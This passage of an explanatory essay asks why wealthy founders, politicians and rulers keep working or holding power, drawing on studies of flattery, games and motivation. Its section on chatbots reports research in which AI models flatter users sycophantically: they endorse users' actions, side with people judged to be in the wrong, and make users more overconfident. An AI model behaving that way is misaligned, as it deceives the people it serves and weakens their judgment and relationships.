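Anthropic's founders decide only three of the company's seven directors with their votes, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Their voting share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. The founders did help select the first trustees, though. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this might protect the company's mission, or might raise doubts about how independent the trustees are.

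Anthropic says the founders have so many votes because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL on the first version of the filing. The amended filing describes the wider structure as consistent with the company's commitment to AI safety. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two unnamed people who said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

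These reasons fit Hobbes's argument fairly well. Someone who wants to run a company in a particular way and expects investors to object needs enough votes to stop them. Control can change hands quickly, as it did at OpenAI. The board had the formal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

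Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO*. So far Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth and have given the trust the power to choose most directors, but they have kept the shareholder votes.

The share structure is weak evidence that Anthropic's founders care more about power than money, because they didn't have to choose. The founders Wasserman studied gave up control because they needed investors, while investors were so eager to own Anthropic that they accepted shares with little say. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on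 the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Extra votes probably didn't cause the difference, since the founders of the most sought-after companies are the ones who can demand them. But the figures don't suggest that the founders of such companies have to accept a lower share price in exchange for control.

If the founders carry it out, the pledge is stronger evidence that they aren't working mainly for personal wealth. But a founder might give away shares and keep votes either out of a wish for power or to achieve something that requires power. These motives would lead to different behaviour if another organization became clearly better placed to pursue the mission, because a founder who cared only about the mission would then hand over control.

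### The value of a seat in Congress

Many politicians could earn more elsewhere, so their decisions to stay can show how much they value office. In *A Political Economy Model of Congressional Careers* (2005), Diermeier, Keane and Merlo estimated this value for members of the United States Congress between 1947 and 1994, using data on who ran again, who won and what jobs members took after leaving.

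In their model, a member nearing the end of a term can run again, try for higher office, take a job in the private or public sector, or retire. Each option is worth its pay, any other satisfaction it brings, and its effect on later choices. The economists worked backwards from the end of a career, when there are no later choices to consider. They then searched for the values that made the model's predictions match members' real decisions as closely as possible.

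A simplified version shows how the non-pay part comes out. Let y be a member's pay for the next term, b the benefit of office besides pay, f the value of the term to their later career, and o what they could earn outside during the same period. If losing an election costs nothing except the seat, a member should run when:

y + b + f > o

Suppose, using invented figures, that a first-term representative earns $130,000 a year and could earn $250,000 as a lobbyist. A second two-year term costs her $240,000 in lost pay. Diermeier and colleagues estimated that winning re-election to the House for the first time raises later private-sector pay by 4.4%. For her, that is $11,000 a year, or $165,000 over 15 years if we ignore interest. This leaves her $75,000 short, so if most people in her position run again, most of them must value two years in the House at $75,000 or more on top of the pay.

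Without the 4.4%, the same decision would have implied a value of $240,000. What looks like love of office can partly be an investment in a later career, especially in the Senate, where winning re-election for the first time raised later pay by 16.7%. Even so, Diermeier and colleagues found that office had large rewards besides pay, particularly for senators.

The model also distinguishes members who value important legislative achievements from those who don't. This partly separates the use of power from the perks of office, but b still combines influence, status and interesting work. The method also assumes that members judge their chances and prospects well. If a representative stays because she wrongly believes that nobody outside would hire her, the model will overstate how much she values the job.

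Most members of Congress aren't billionaires either. For someone with a huge fortune, the money terms y, f and o drop out, as in the work model, leaving only b. Such a person will hold office whenever they value it more than anything else they could do with the time.

### Billionaires who seek office

*Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2024) found that more than 11% of the world's billionaires had held or sought political office. They tended to seek influential positions. This is consistent with wanting to affect what happens, but influential positions also bring more status.

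The rate was much higher in autocracies than in democracies. Hobbes's argument predicts this difference, because a fortune is less safe where courts can't protect it from the government. A seat in the legislature may give a businessman allies, warning of trouble or immunity from prosecution. Wanting power only for itself doesn't obviously explain the difference.

However, autocratic governments also bring rich people into legislatures to monitor them or reward their loyalty, and some officials become billionaires because they hold office. Researchers could test this better by following people who were already rich to see whether more of them sought office after their property became less secure.

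Almost nine in ten billionaires had never sought office, but they may still have wanted power. They could fund candidates or buy newspapers without campaigning, and many already had tens of thousands of employees.

### Rulers who can't afford to stop

Some rulers face prison, exile or death if they leave office. The political scientist Hein Goemans built the Archigos dataset with Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza. It records how each national leader since 1875 left office and what happened to them in the following year. Leaders who leave through elections, term limits or other regular procedures usually remain free in their own country. Those removed by force are far more likely to be imprisoned, exiled or killed.

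This can keep a tired ruler at work. Suppose a dictator with ten years to live would enjoy retirement, and count the pleasure of it as 20 units over the ten years. Prison or death would cost him 100. If he steps down, his successor will punish him with a probability of 40%. If he stays, he has a 2% chance of being overthrown each year, which adds up to about 18% over the decade, and an 80% chance of punishment if it happens. The two choices are worth:

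Leave: 20 − 0.40 × 100 = −20

Stay: 0 − 0.18 × 0.80 × 100 = −14

The ruler in this example stays in office, although he would rather retire. If someone could guarantee his safety, leaving would be worth 20 and he would go. These figures are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result. If his chance of being overthrown were 5% a year, staying would be worth about −32 and he would do better to leave now, so fear keeps a ruler in office only if holding office protects him.

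Goemans applied similar reasoning to war in *War and Punishment* (2000). Some leaders expect to lose power and be punished whether their country loses a war narrowly or badly, so they have little reason to accept a moderate defeat. They keep fighting in the hope of a victory that would save them. Officials in this position carry on because they have no acceptable way out, though they may look determined.

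Promises of safety can help persuade rulers to leave, but they are hard to make credible. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 but remained head of the army for another eight years, then became a senator for life with legal immunity. British police still arrested him in London in October 1998, at the request of a Spanish judge. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric, 2018) found that leaders responsible for atrocities became far less likely to go into exile after 1998, but found no such change for other leaders. Charles Taylor of Liberia did accept exile in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria handed him over three years later, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

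Offering leaders money to leave office doesn't solve this problem. The Ibrahim Prize gives $5 million over ten years to African leaders who won office democratically, governed well and left when their terms ended. In many years, its committee has chosen no winner. A leader who has stolen far more than $5 million hardly needs the prize, and one who fears prison can't use it to buy safety.

Some people cling to power for reasons other than fear. The Roman emperors Diocletian and Maximian abdicated on the same day in 305. Diocletian retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast, and when others urged him to return to power, he is supposed to have said that they wouldn't ask if they could see the cabbages he had planted. Maximian came out of retirement twice to try to regain power and died in 310 after the second attempt failed. He would have been much safer if he had stayed retired, although retirement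 had risks too, since a later emperor had Diocletian's wife and daughter killed.

### A position nobody could take away

If nobody could take a person's fortune, freedom or post, whether or not they worked, c would be zero. Hobbes's reason for seeking more power would disappear, as would the fear of prison, exile or death. Founders wouldn't need extra votes to hold off investors. The wish for autonomy would no longer be a reason to work either, because nobody could interfere with the person.

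Even if leaders couldn't lose their positions, the wish to influence other people would remain. So would any goal that requires power, such as passing a law or directing a company's research, and the appeal of the status and enjoyment that come from the work itself. A secure position alone wouldn't satisfy these wishes. A king who can't lose his throne can skip his council's meetings, but he then has no part in the decisions made there. Someone who mainly wanted to hold the position could therefore stop working, while someone who wanted to use it would have to continue unless something else gave them the same feeling of influence.

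Hobbes thought that once kings have secured their power with laws at home and wars abroad, a new desire takes over. Some want fame from new conquests. Others turn to "ease and sensual pleasure", or want to be admired and "flattered for excellence in some art".

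## Enjoyment, purpose and identity in work

Very rich people usually explain that they still work because they like it or feel lost without it. They seldom mention status or fear. Rafael Nadal, for example, retired from tennis in 2024 with a fortune of $220 million and now runs a growing hotel business. He likes to work and dislikes waking up without knowing what to do, according to Royle (2026), in *Despite a $220 million net worth, Rafael Nadal says he won't retire*.

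In the work model, people who like their job have a high a, the enjoyment of work, and people who feel lost without it have a low d, the value of the leisure given up. Suppose Ana gets 10 units of enjoyment from her job and values the leisure it costs her at 7. Ben gets only 4 units from his job, but he has no hobbies and all his friends are at the office, so he values his leisure at 1. Both are 3 units better off working. But Ben might retire if he had a hobby and a few friends outside work, whereas Ana already has those things and works anyway.

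Tom Grogan's experience seems closer to Ben's. He co-founded the British branch of the restaurant chain Wingstop and sold a majority stake for £400 million. He told Fortune (2025) that the business had occupied his whole mind for seven years, and that when it was over he thought, "Now what?" Royle reports that he found life without work boring and soon planned another venture.

### Three needs

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onward, is the best-known psychological account of why people enjoy some activities for their own sake. It holds that people are more motivated and feel better when what they do meets their needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness.

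Competence is the feeling of handling something difficult and getting better at it. A founder might learn on Monday that a tenth of her customers can't complete a payment, work with an engineer to find the fault on Wednesday, and watch sales recover by Friday. Few hobbies give such quick and clear results.

Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly, for reasons one agrees with. A founder who spends a whole day with a regulator may still be acting autonomously, if she thinks the approval is worth the trouble. In the research on power, autonomy meant freedom from other people's influence. A chief executive with a full diary may have little of that freedom but a lot of autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, which could be why she puts up with a job she could afford to leave.

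Relatedness is closeness to other people. A founder may have lunch with a partner she has known for ten years, and an employee may trust her enough to admit a serious mistake. If she sells the company, she may lose dozens of these daily contacts at once. In retirement she can do whatever she likes, but she may not be good at hobbies such as golf, and her friends may still be at work during the day.

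Wealth and status aren't among the three needs, so the theory suggests they will disappoint people who get them without meeting those needs. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, had expected success to bring him adoration. He described the stock market listing that made him a billionaire as one of the saddest periods of his life, according to Fortune. He was still running the company, so he can't have been sad because he missed the work. Some of the sadness founders report after a sale may likewise come from disappointment with money and admiration rather than a need for work.

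The theory is of limited use here because the needs it describes are so broad. Almost any job that someone likes will meet them to some degree, and so will raising children, singing in a choir or playing some video games. The theory explains why a founder might enjoy her week, but not why she couldn't enjoy one spent differently.

### Sergey Brin's return to Google

Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder whose fortune is now about $235 billion, gave up his post as president of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2019. He was in his forties and planned to spend his days studying physics in cafés, but the pandemic closed them. He later told students at Stanford that he had been "spiraling" and had felt less sharp (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*). When Google let a few employees back into its offices, he went too, and began working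 on what became Gemini, the company's main AI model. He said that having a "technical creative outlet" was very rewarding and that staying retired would have been a big mistake.

By 2023, Brin was going into the office three or four times a week, working with researchers and holding weekly discussions of new AI research. In a 2025 memo, he recommended that staff come in at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the sweet spot for productivity.

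Brin sits on Alphabet's board but has no executive title, yet he still had a good deal of influence in 2026. According to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), he urged hundreds of employees at a meeting in April to move faster, after the rival company Anthropic had previewed a powerful new model. One of Cai's sources said that Brin had used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources toward particular projects, including recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. In August, Google replaced the head of its AI laboratory with his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had Brin's backing, according to another source.

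Brin's case shows that a person can have every comfort money can buy and a hobby he chose himself, and still be unhappy. But it was not a fair test of retirement, because plenty of people with ordinary jobs also struggled in 2020, and a man who had planned to spend his days in cafés might have been happy if they had stayed open. Brin also told the story years after he had gone back, when he had good reason to see the return as the right choice, and founders who enjoy retirement seldom give talks about it.

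It is also hard to say which motive brought him back, because he had several reasons to return. He liked technical work. Google had led AI research until OpenAI caught it off guard by releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. That put at risk both his company's rank and his own fortune, which depends heavily on Alphabet's share price.

By Brin's account, he was unhappy in retirement and had started to go back before there was a crisis, since Google's offices began to reopen before ChatGPT came out. This is slight evidence that boredom or enjoyment explains his return better than it explains the 60-hour weeks he later recommended. A long period with Google safely ahead would be a better test, because there would be no crisis or threat to its rank, but Google soon lost the lead it took in November 2025.

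The missing title also leaves his motive unclear. A co-founder whom everyone listens to can spend his time with researchers and leave the budget meetings to someone else. That would suit someone who enjoys the technical work, but also someone who wants influence without having to answer for the results.

### Founders who sold and felt lost

Vinay Hiremath co-founded the video messaging company Loom and was its chief technology officer. The software company Atlassian bought Loom for $975 million. *Loom's founder reveals painful insecurities after selling a startup for $1 billion* (Gerut, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Hiremath published a blog post about not knowing what to do with his life. He had left the merged company and given up a $60 million pay package, although he found that hard.

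Hiremath then spent a year on false starts, which he describes in *I am rich and have no idea what to do*. He met more than 70 investors and founders in robotics within two weeks, then realised that he mostly wanted to look like Elon Musk. He travelled for six months with his girlfriend and then left her. He climbed in the Himalayas without training, and ran so short of oxygen that he hallucinated while lowering himself down cliffs. He spent four weeks recruiting people for Musk's government cost-cutting project, enjoyed it, and quit before he was due to move to Washington. Then he flew to Hawaii to study physics.

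In Deci and Ryan's terms, Hiremath had plenty of choice but little autonomy, because there was nothing he wholeheartedly wanted to do. He wrote that he had "infinite freedom" and no idea how to use it. He later told Hampton, a club for founders, how much of his identity he had invested in Loom. But the sale can't be the only cause. In the post, he says he had already lost himself when the company first laid people off, because his ego was tied to its success.

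Hiremath ended up with nearly the same plan that had failed for Brin, which was to study physics. He told Hampton that he spent five to eight hours a day on physics and engineering. Studying physics can evidently keep a rich man occupied, at least for a while, so Brin's unhappiness doesn't show that studying is too unexciting for people like him.

Some founders leave without much distress. In *Beginning's End*, Rouse (2016) studied how technology founders detach themselves from what they built. She interviewed 34 founders over two years, and most of their stories were about successful exits. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, she writes that the founders approached their work in two main ways.

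Founders she calls self-fortifying wanted money, learning and ego gratification, and treated the company mainly as a way to get their ideas into the world. They kept having new ideas and were often involved in the next company before they left the old one. Leaving excited them, and some no longer cared what happened to the firm. Founders she calls stewarding wanted to work in a team and do some good, and thought the company was worth sustaining. They put off thinking about their own future until they left, and then felt sadness and loss. Many took a break, and many later started another company.

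The stewards grieved even after a good sale, which suggests that they cared about more than the company's success. They may also have missed the people, or their identity as the company's founders. The self-fortifying founders thought of themselves as entrepreneurs in general, an identity they could keep after selling.

The blog A Smart Bear, by a founder who felt this sadness himself, claims that almost all founders feel it after a sale, even a very successful one. Rouse's interviews are evidence against this, though a sample of 34 can't show how common each reaction is.

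People who leave their own business may not suffer much if they have other work to go to. Nikolova, Nikolaev and Popova (2020), in *The perceived well-being and health costs of exiting self-employment*, used German survey data from 1985 to 2017 and found that people who moved from self-employment to a salaried job became slightly more satisfied with their lives and health. Few of them were probably rich, but the result suggests that people can lose their own business without losing what they need from work.

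### What founders do after a sale

Practical Founders' *Most SaaS Founders Do It Again After a Successful Exit* estimates that more than 80% of founders start something else after selling. The figure is one man's impression of the hundreds of software founders he knows, and he is less likely to know those who retired after selling.

Cumming, Walz and Werth, in *The Dynamics of Entrepreneurial Careers in High-Tech Ventures*, collected the career histories of 243 founders who had left 111 technology companies backed by venture capital. Their counts give this breakdown:

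| After leaving the company | Founders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Founded another company | 50 | 21% |
| Founded another and invested in start-ups | 11 | 5% |
| Invested in start-ups only | 30 | 12% |
| Took a job | 136 | 56% |
| Reported no activity | 16 | 7% |

Only about a quarter of the founders started another company, but Cumming and colleagues counted only those who did so as their next position, so they missed anyone who spent a year or two in a job first. Very few seem to have stopped working altogether, though the data came largely from LinkedIn and personal websites, which retired people have little reason to update. Many of the founders must also have needed a salary, since some of the companies had failed and others hadn't yet been sold or listed.

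Success made founders more likely to stay in the start-up world. Those whose companies had gone public were over 35 percentage points more likely to found another company or invest in one. In a smaller sample with data on the size of the payoff, the extra activity came mainly from investing, and the effect on founding again wasn't statistically significant. Even a single investment counted, and that might take a few afternoons. So rich founders may be working as hard as ever, or they may have taken up something much lighter that keeps them in touch with old friends. The result is compatible with both.

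*Income and Tax Consequences of Selling Ownership Stakes* (Moon and Wu, 2026) uses tax records, which include people who no longer appear online, to compare 6,620 Canadians who sold their entire stake in a private company with similar owners who sold at least five years later. Before the sale, 73% of the sellers earned a wage. Over the next four years, that share fell by 6.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Sellers were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to own a new business. Moon and Wu conclude that owners sell for a "quiet life" and rarely start another business.

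"Quiet life" seems too strong a description for the younger sellers. Among those aged 35 to 44, the chance of earning a wage fell by only 3%, compared with 20% among those aged 55 to 64 and 33% among those over 65. Many of the older owners probably sold as part of retiring, and Moon and Wu present their results as descriptive for that reason. The main sample also leaves out anyone who owned more than one company, so it excludes founders who had already started their next one.

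The bigger problem is that the firms were small, with an average book value of about 35,000 Canadian dollars. Many owners must have sold for more than that, but most surely still needed an income. Isen, Richmond and colleagues studied larger payouts in *Buyouts with Payouts*, linking American tax records to private equity purchases of companies. Employment and earnings fell among the existing staff. The drop lasted for managers, older workers and the highly paid, and much of it came from people who had both owned part of the firm and worked there. Some of these people presumably took the money and left, but the new owners may have pushed others out.

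None of these studies separates out founders worth hundreds of millions, but together they make it doubtful that most people who have started one company feel compelled to start another.

### Wanting the work or wanting its result

"I love what I do" can mean that someone enjoys the activity or that they care about what it achieves. The difference strongly affects whether anything else could replace the work. Someone who wants absorbing problems may be content with any good problem, but someone who wants a disease cured will not be satisfied by the feeling of curing it if people still have the disease.

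Suppose an hour in the laboratory brings a biologist e units of enjoyment. It also raises the chance of a cure by a small amount m, and she values a cure at V. The hour is then worth:

e + mV

The enjoyment term in the work model covers e, the enjoyment of the work itself, but not mV, the value a person places on what the work achieves. Suppose Clara and David are looking for a cure for the same disease, and that e is 1 and mV is 9 for Clara, while e is 9 and mV is 1 for David. Both value an hour of leisure at 5, so both work, and a visitor to the laboratory couldn't tell that their motives differ. If another team then finds the cure, mV falls to zero for both. Clara is delighted and either stops working or looks for another disease to cure. David is a little sorry, but he keeps working on whatever problem interests him most.

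Clara could also stop working because someone deceived her. If a colleague faked the trial results, she would go home just as happily, but patients would still be dying and she wouldn't have got what she wanted. If she discovered the fraud, she would be furious and go back to work. If David spent a year on a problem that turned out to be fake, he might feel foolish, but he would still have enjoyed the year.

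Asking people whether they work for enjoyment or for the result doesn't help much. Most people who do well at something both enjoy it and want it to succeed, so either answer is partly true. They also have a reason to name the result, since it sounds better in an interview.

People may not know why they keep working. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. People think longer about their motives for a career, but that also gives them more time to come up with a plausible explanation.

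In an unusually frank post, Hiremath wrote that he had told himself he was learning physics to prepare for a company that makes physical things, but that he was happy learning it and this was a goal in itself. Near the start of the post, he said he no longer had the same desire for status, and a few paragraphs later he admitted that he had wanted to look like Musk.

Behaviour can show what people enjoy, especially when nobody is paying or watching. In 1971, Deci had students solve puzzles over three sessions. During a break in each session, he left them alone for eight minutes with the puzzles and some magazines, and measured their enjoyment by the time they spent on the puzzles. Students whom he had paid for each solution in the second session spent less of the break on puzzles in the third, when the pay stopped. The experiment was small, but a 1999 review of 128 studies by Deci, Richard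 Koestner and Ryan found that expected rewards often have this effect. The same measure could work for founders, since one who still writes code on holiday for a program nobody will use probably enjoys writing code.

Dull work is a good test of whether someone cares more about the result than about enjoying the work. Someone who mainly wants a drug to reach patients will spend months on manufacturing paperwork if necessary, while someone who wants interesting problems will find a reason to stay in the laboratory. A person who cares about the result should also want to know if the drug doesn't work, and should be willing to hand the project to anyone who could do it better. Founders who want to be the ones who succeed will find it hard to hand over the project, even if they sincerely care about patients.

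By these tests, Brin doesn't seem to work purely for enjoyment. He has pushed Google to put resources into AI that improves itself, even though it would reduce the need for people to do the technical work he finds so rewarding. But it may simply be the most interesting problem at Google. He seems to want Google to be the company that builds powerful AI, whether for rank or money or because he trusts Google more than its rivals. If he only wanted somebody to build it, Anthropic's progress in April would have been good news, but he told his own staff to hurry.

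Even a change of project can be hard to interpret. The American charity March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. After the vaccine succeeded, the charity could have closed, but its leaders turned to birth defects. They may have wanted to protect children all along and begun with the most frightening disease, or they may have enjoyed running a large charity and needed something else for it to do.

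## How far these drives can be satisfied artificially

Someone who works for a feeling might be able to get it elsewhere. An insincere compliment can feel like respect, and a win in a video game can feel like mastery. Such substitutes could draw people away from work if they respond to them, keep coming back for them, and then want real respect or mastery less. Plenty of evidence shows that people respond to artificial substitutes and often prefer them, but there is much less evidence that they then give up on the real thing.

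### Flattery of chief executives

Powerful people have always had flatterers, so flattery is a long-tested substitute for respect. In *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed 451 chief executives of American companies with more than $100 million in sales, along with the managers and directors who dealt with them. Over the previous year, the average manager or director had given the chief executive 3.6 compliments that slightly exaggerated his or her strategic insight, and had expressed agreement 3.3 times without fully sharing the opinion.

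The researchers contacted about 13 such people for each chief executive who responded. If those who didn't reply flattered as often as those who did, a typical chief executive received 13 × (3.6 + 3.3) ≈ 90 pieces of flattery a year, or nearly two a week.

Chief executives who received more flattery were more likely to overrate their own judgment and leadership, though the correlation was modest, at 0.24. On average, a chief executive who received more flattery than 84% of the others would be more overconfident than about 59% of them.

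When their companies did badly, overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy, and the poor results tended to continue. At struggling companies, flattery one standard deviation above the average ultimately raised a chief executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%. If one in ten would otherwise lose the job, about one in six would with that much flattery.

Park and colleagues found that the flattered chief executives heard about as much negative information about their companies as the others did, so the flattered ones seem to have explained it away. The amount of flattery a chief executive received was also almost unrelated to what their own colleagues really thought of their ability.

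Praise in the press was also linked to the same reluctance to change strategy, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for flattery from colleagues. Chief executives probably care more about other business leaders' opinions than journalists'.

This was a survey rather than an experiment, so the overconfidence may have come first, since overconfident people may attract flatterers or seek compliments. The results held for 313 chief executives whose earlier overconfidence the researchers could account for, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

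The chief executives believed the flattery, but the study doesn't show that it satisfied them. Flattery may have made them worse at the job, since they kept strategies they should have changed, but nothing suggests that they lost interest in running the company.

Managers who flatter their chief executive quickly grow resentful, according to research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald described in INSEAD Knowledge. The article gives the example of Al Dunlap, an executive whose managers may have thought it safest to flatter him but were quick to help investigators when he was in trouble. A leader can therefore lose respect while receiving more and more signs of it. A chatbot has no career to protect and no reason to turn on its user, so its flattery could continue for much longer.

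### Flattery by machines

Praise from a computer can please people who know it means nothing. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. They told some players that its praise reflected a careful analysis of their answers, and told others that the praise had nothing to do with their answers. The rest got no praise.

In one experiment, players who knew that a computer's praise was empty still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than players who got no praise. They responded much like the players who believed the praise was sincere. The experiment was small and brief, so it can't show whether empty praise keeps its appeal over time.

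Some products now offer an audience with no people in it. SocialAI, an app released by the developer Michael Sayman in 2024, looks like an ordinary social network, but all of a user's followers are bots. Users can choose the kinds of followers they want, such as fans or critics. The use of bots is disclosed, so anyone who enjoys the attention knows it doesn't come from people. The app's existence doesn't show how many people find such attention satisfying.

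Research on today's chatbots has examined sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them rather than what is accurate. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writer the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

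Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who talked to the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

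Feeling superior to other people is closer to the status motive than feeling right about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss politics with chatbots. Flattering chatbots made people more certain of their views and more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People also considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and preferred them to chatbots that disagreed.

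A longer experiment found no such boost. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, recruited 1,364 Americans and asked most of them to discuss personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. By the end, people with a flattering chatbot didn't rate themselves significantly higher, compared with the average person, than people with a neutral one. They rated themselves slightly higher compared with people they knew, but this difference could have been chance.

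The topics may explain the difference, since people can feel clever more easily after winning a political argument than after talking about their sleep. Or the boost may wear off quickly. Either way, there isn't much evidence that a chatbot can give people a lasting sense of high rank.

A chatbot seems able to make people feel understood and valued. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated a flattering chatbot 0.73 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for validation and recognition of their strengths. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the neutral one about 70% of the time.

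Many people prefer a flattering chatbot when given a choice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

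More flattery isn't always more appealing. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same AI model. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to flatter the user, either mildly or heavily. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.7 for respectfulness and the heavily flattering version 4.5. But they rated neither flattering version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

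The ordinary version of the chatbot was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time in one test. Most people may already get about as much agreement as they want, so adding more may make little difference. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

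Testing whether the artificial signal replaces the real one is harder, but Ibrahim and colleagues came close. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the flattering chatbot felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. We would expect this if the chatbot had met some of their need for sympathy.

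Over three weeks, though, people with the flattering chatbot spent just as much time with others as people with the neutral one. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social life, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The statistical analysis suggests that this was partly because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

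The chatbot therefore made human interaction seem a bit worse but didn't lead people to seek less of it. A longer trial might turn out differently. The chatbot's other effects stayed level or faded over the three weeks, but people felt increasingly understood by it, so they hadn't begun to tire of that feeling.

The participants in these studies were ordinary Americans who were paid to take part, and probably few were competing to run an industry. A chatbot can't give a founder the respect of the particular rivals he wants to impress, though it might persuade him that they secretly respect him. Courtiers have long offered powerful people similar flattery.

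### Games and working hours

Competence and autonomy, two of the three needs in self-determination theory, are easier to supply than admiration because nobody else has to take part. In one of the four studies in *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006), students who felt more capable and more free while playing Super Mario 64 enjoyed it more and were keener to play again. In another, a survey of people who played online games together, those who felt closer to other players also enjoyed playing more.

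These are mostly correlations, and people who like a game may describe everything about it more favourably. But it makes sense that games can make people feel competent, because a well-designed game gives players a problem just within their ability, shows at once whether their solution worked, and then gives them a slightly harder one. Few jobs do this so reliably, and a founder may have to wait three years to find out whether a decision was right.

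The best available estimate of how much games replace work comes from Aguiar and colleagues, who estimated that better games and other computer leisure cut young men's working hours by 2.2%. They didn't observe this effect directly, but calculated it in several steps from diaries in which people recorded how they spent a day.

The economists began with sleep, meals and personal care, which technology presumably hasn't made much more enjoyable. The time young men spent on these beyond the necessary minimum rose by 6.7%. The economists compared groups of young men with different amounts of free time and estimated that computer leisure normally grows 3.3 times as fast as time spent on these activities. Computer leisure would therefore have risen by about 22% (6.7% × 3.3) without better technology, which leaves 38 points of the 60% rise attributable to better technology.

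Computer leisure took up 7.8% of young men's free time, so the improvement affected only a small part of their leisure. The economists then divided by 1.19, an estimate of how strongly people adjust their free time when its value changes:

0.078 × 38.3% ÷ 1.19 = 2.5%

An hour off became 2.5% more valuable, which in the theory has the same effect on hours as a 2.5% pay cut. Earlier research on pay suggests that a 1% cut reduces working hours by about 0.86%:

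2.5% × 0.86 = 2.2%

That is about 50 minutes for a young man who worked 38.4 hours a week, the average at the start of the period. Young men's actual hours fell by 1.8 a week.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that people respond to a better game as they would to lower pay, and no one tracked whether individual men worked less after buying a console. If people respond half as strongly to pay as Aguiar and colleagues assumed, the estimated effect on hours is also half as large.

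Critics raised other problems with an earlier version of the paper. Quartz noted that the older men in the sample had all levels of skill, but about 75% of the young men were low-skilled because the economists had left out full-time students. The two groups' working hours might therefore have diverged for reasons unrelated to games. The Manhattan Institute argued that young men had mainly given up other leisure for games, and that their working hours had partly recovered after the recession.

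The diaries partly support the point about swapping, since young men's time with television and films fell by 1.6 hours a week while their computer leisure rose by 2.7. This doesn't refute the estimate, because a game that mostly replaces television still makes time off more enjoyable and so can make work less attractive.

The heirs who cut their hours during big sports events are a closer comparison for founders, and they too kept doing most of their work. So games can replace a little work, but nothing suggests that today's games could lead many executives to stop working.

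### A feeling of control

A sense of control may be harder to fake, though one experiment suggests it is possible. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold office workers lottery tickets for $1. Those who had chosen their ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had been assigned one wanted $1.96. She took this as a sign that choosing had given people an illusion of control over the draw.

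Later work casts doubt on this explanation. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people. They found that having a choice rarely made people think they were more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances. People may value a lottery ticket they chose because they like it, without thinking it is more likely to win.

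The power motive also concerns other people. In a strategy game, a player can order a million simulated soldiers into battle, but he knows that nobody has obeyed him. Someone who leads a group of 40 players in an online game must persuade people to turn up on time and follow a plan, so he has real influence over them even though the goal is fictional.

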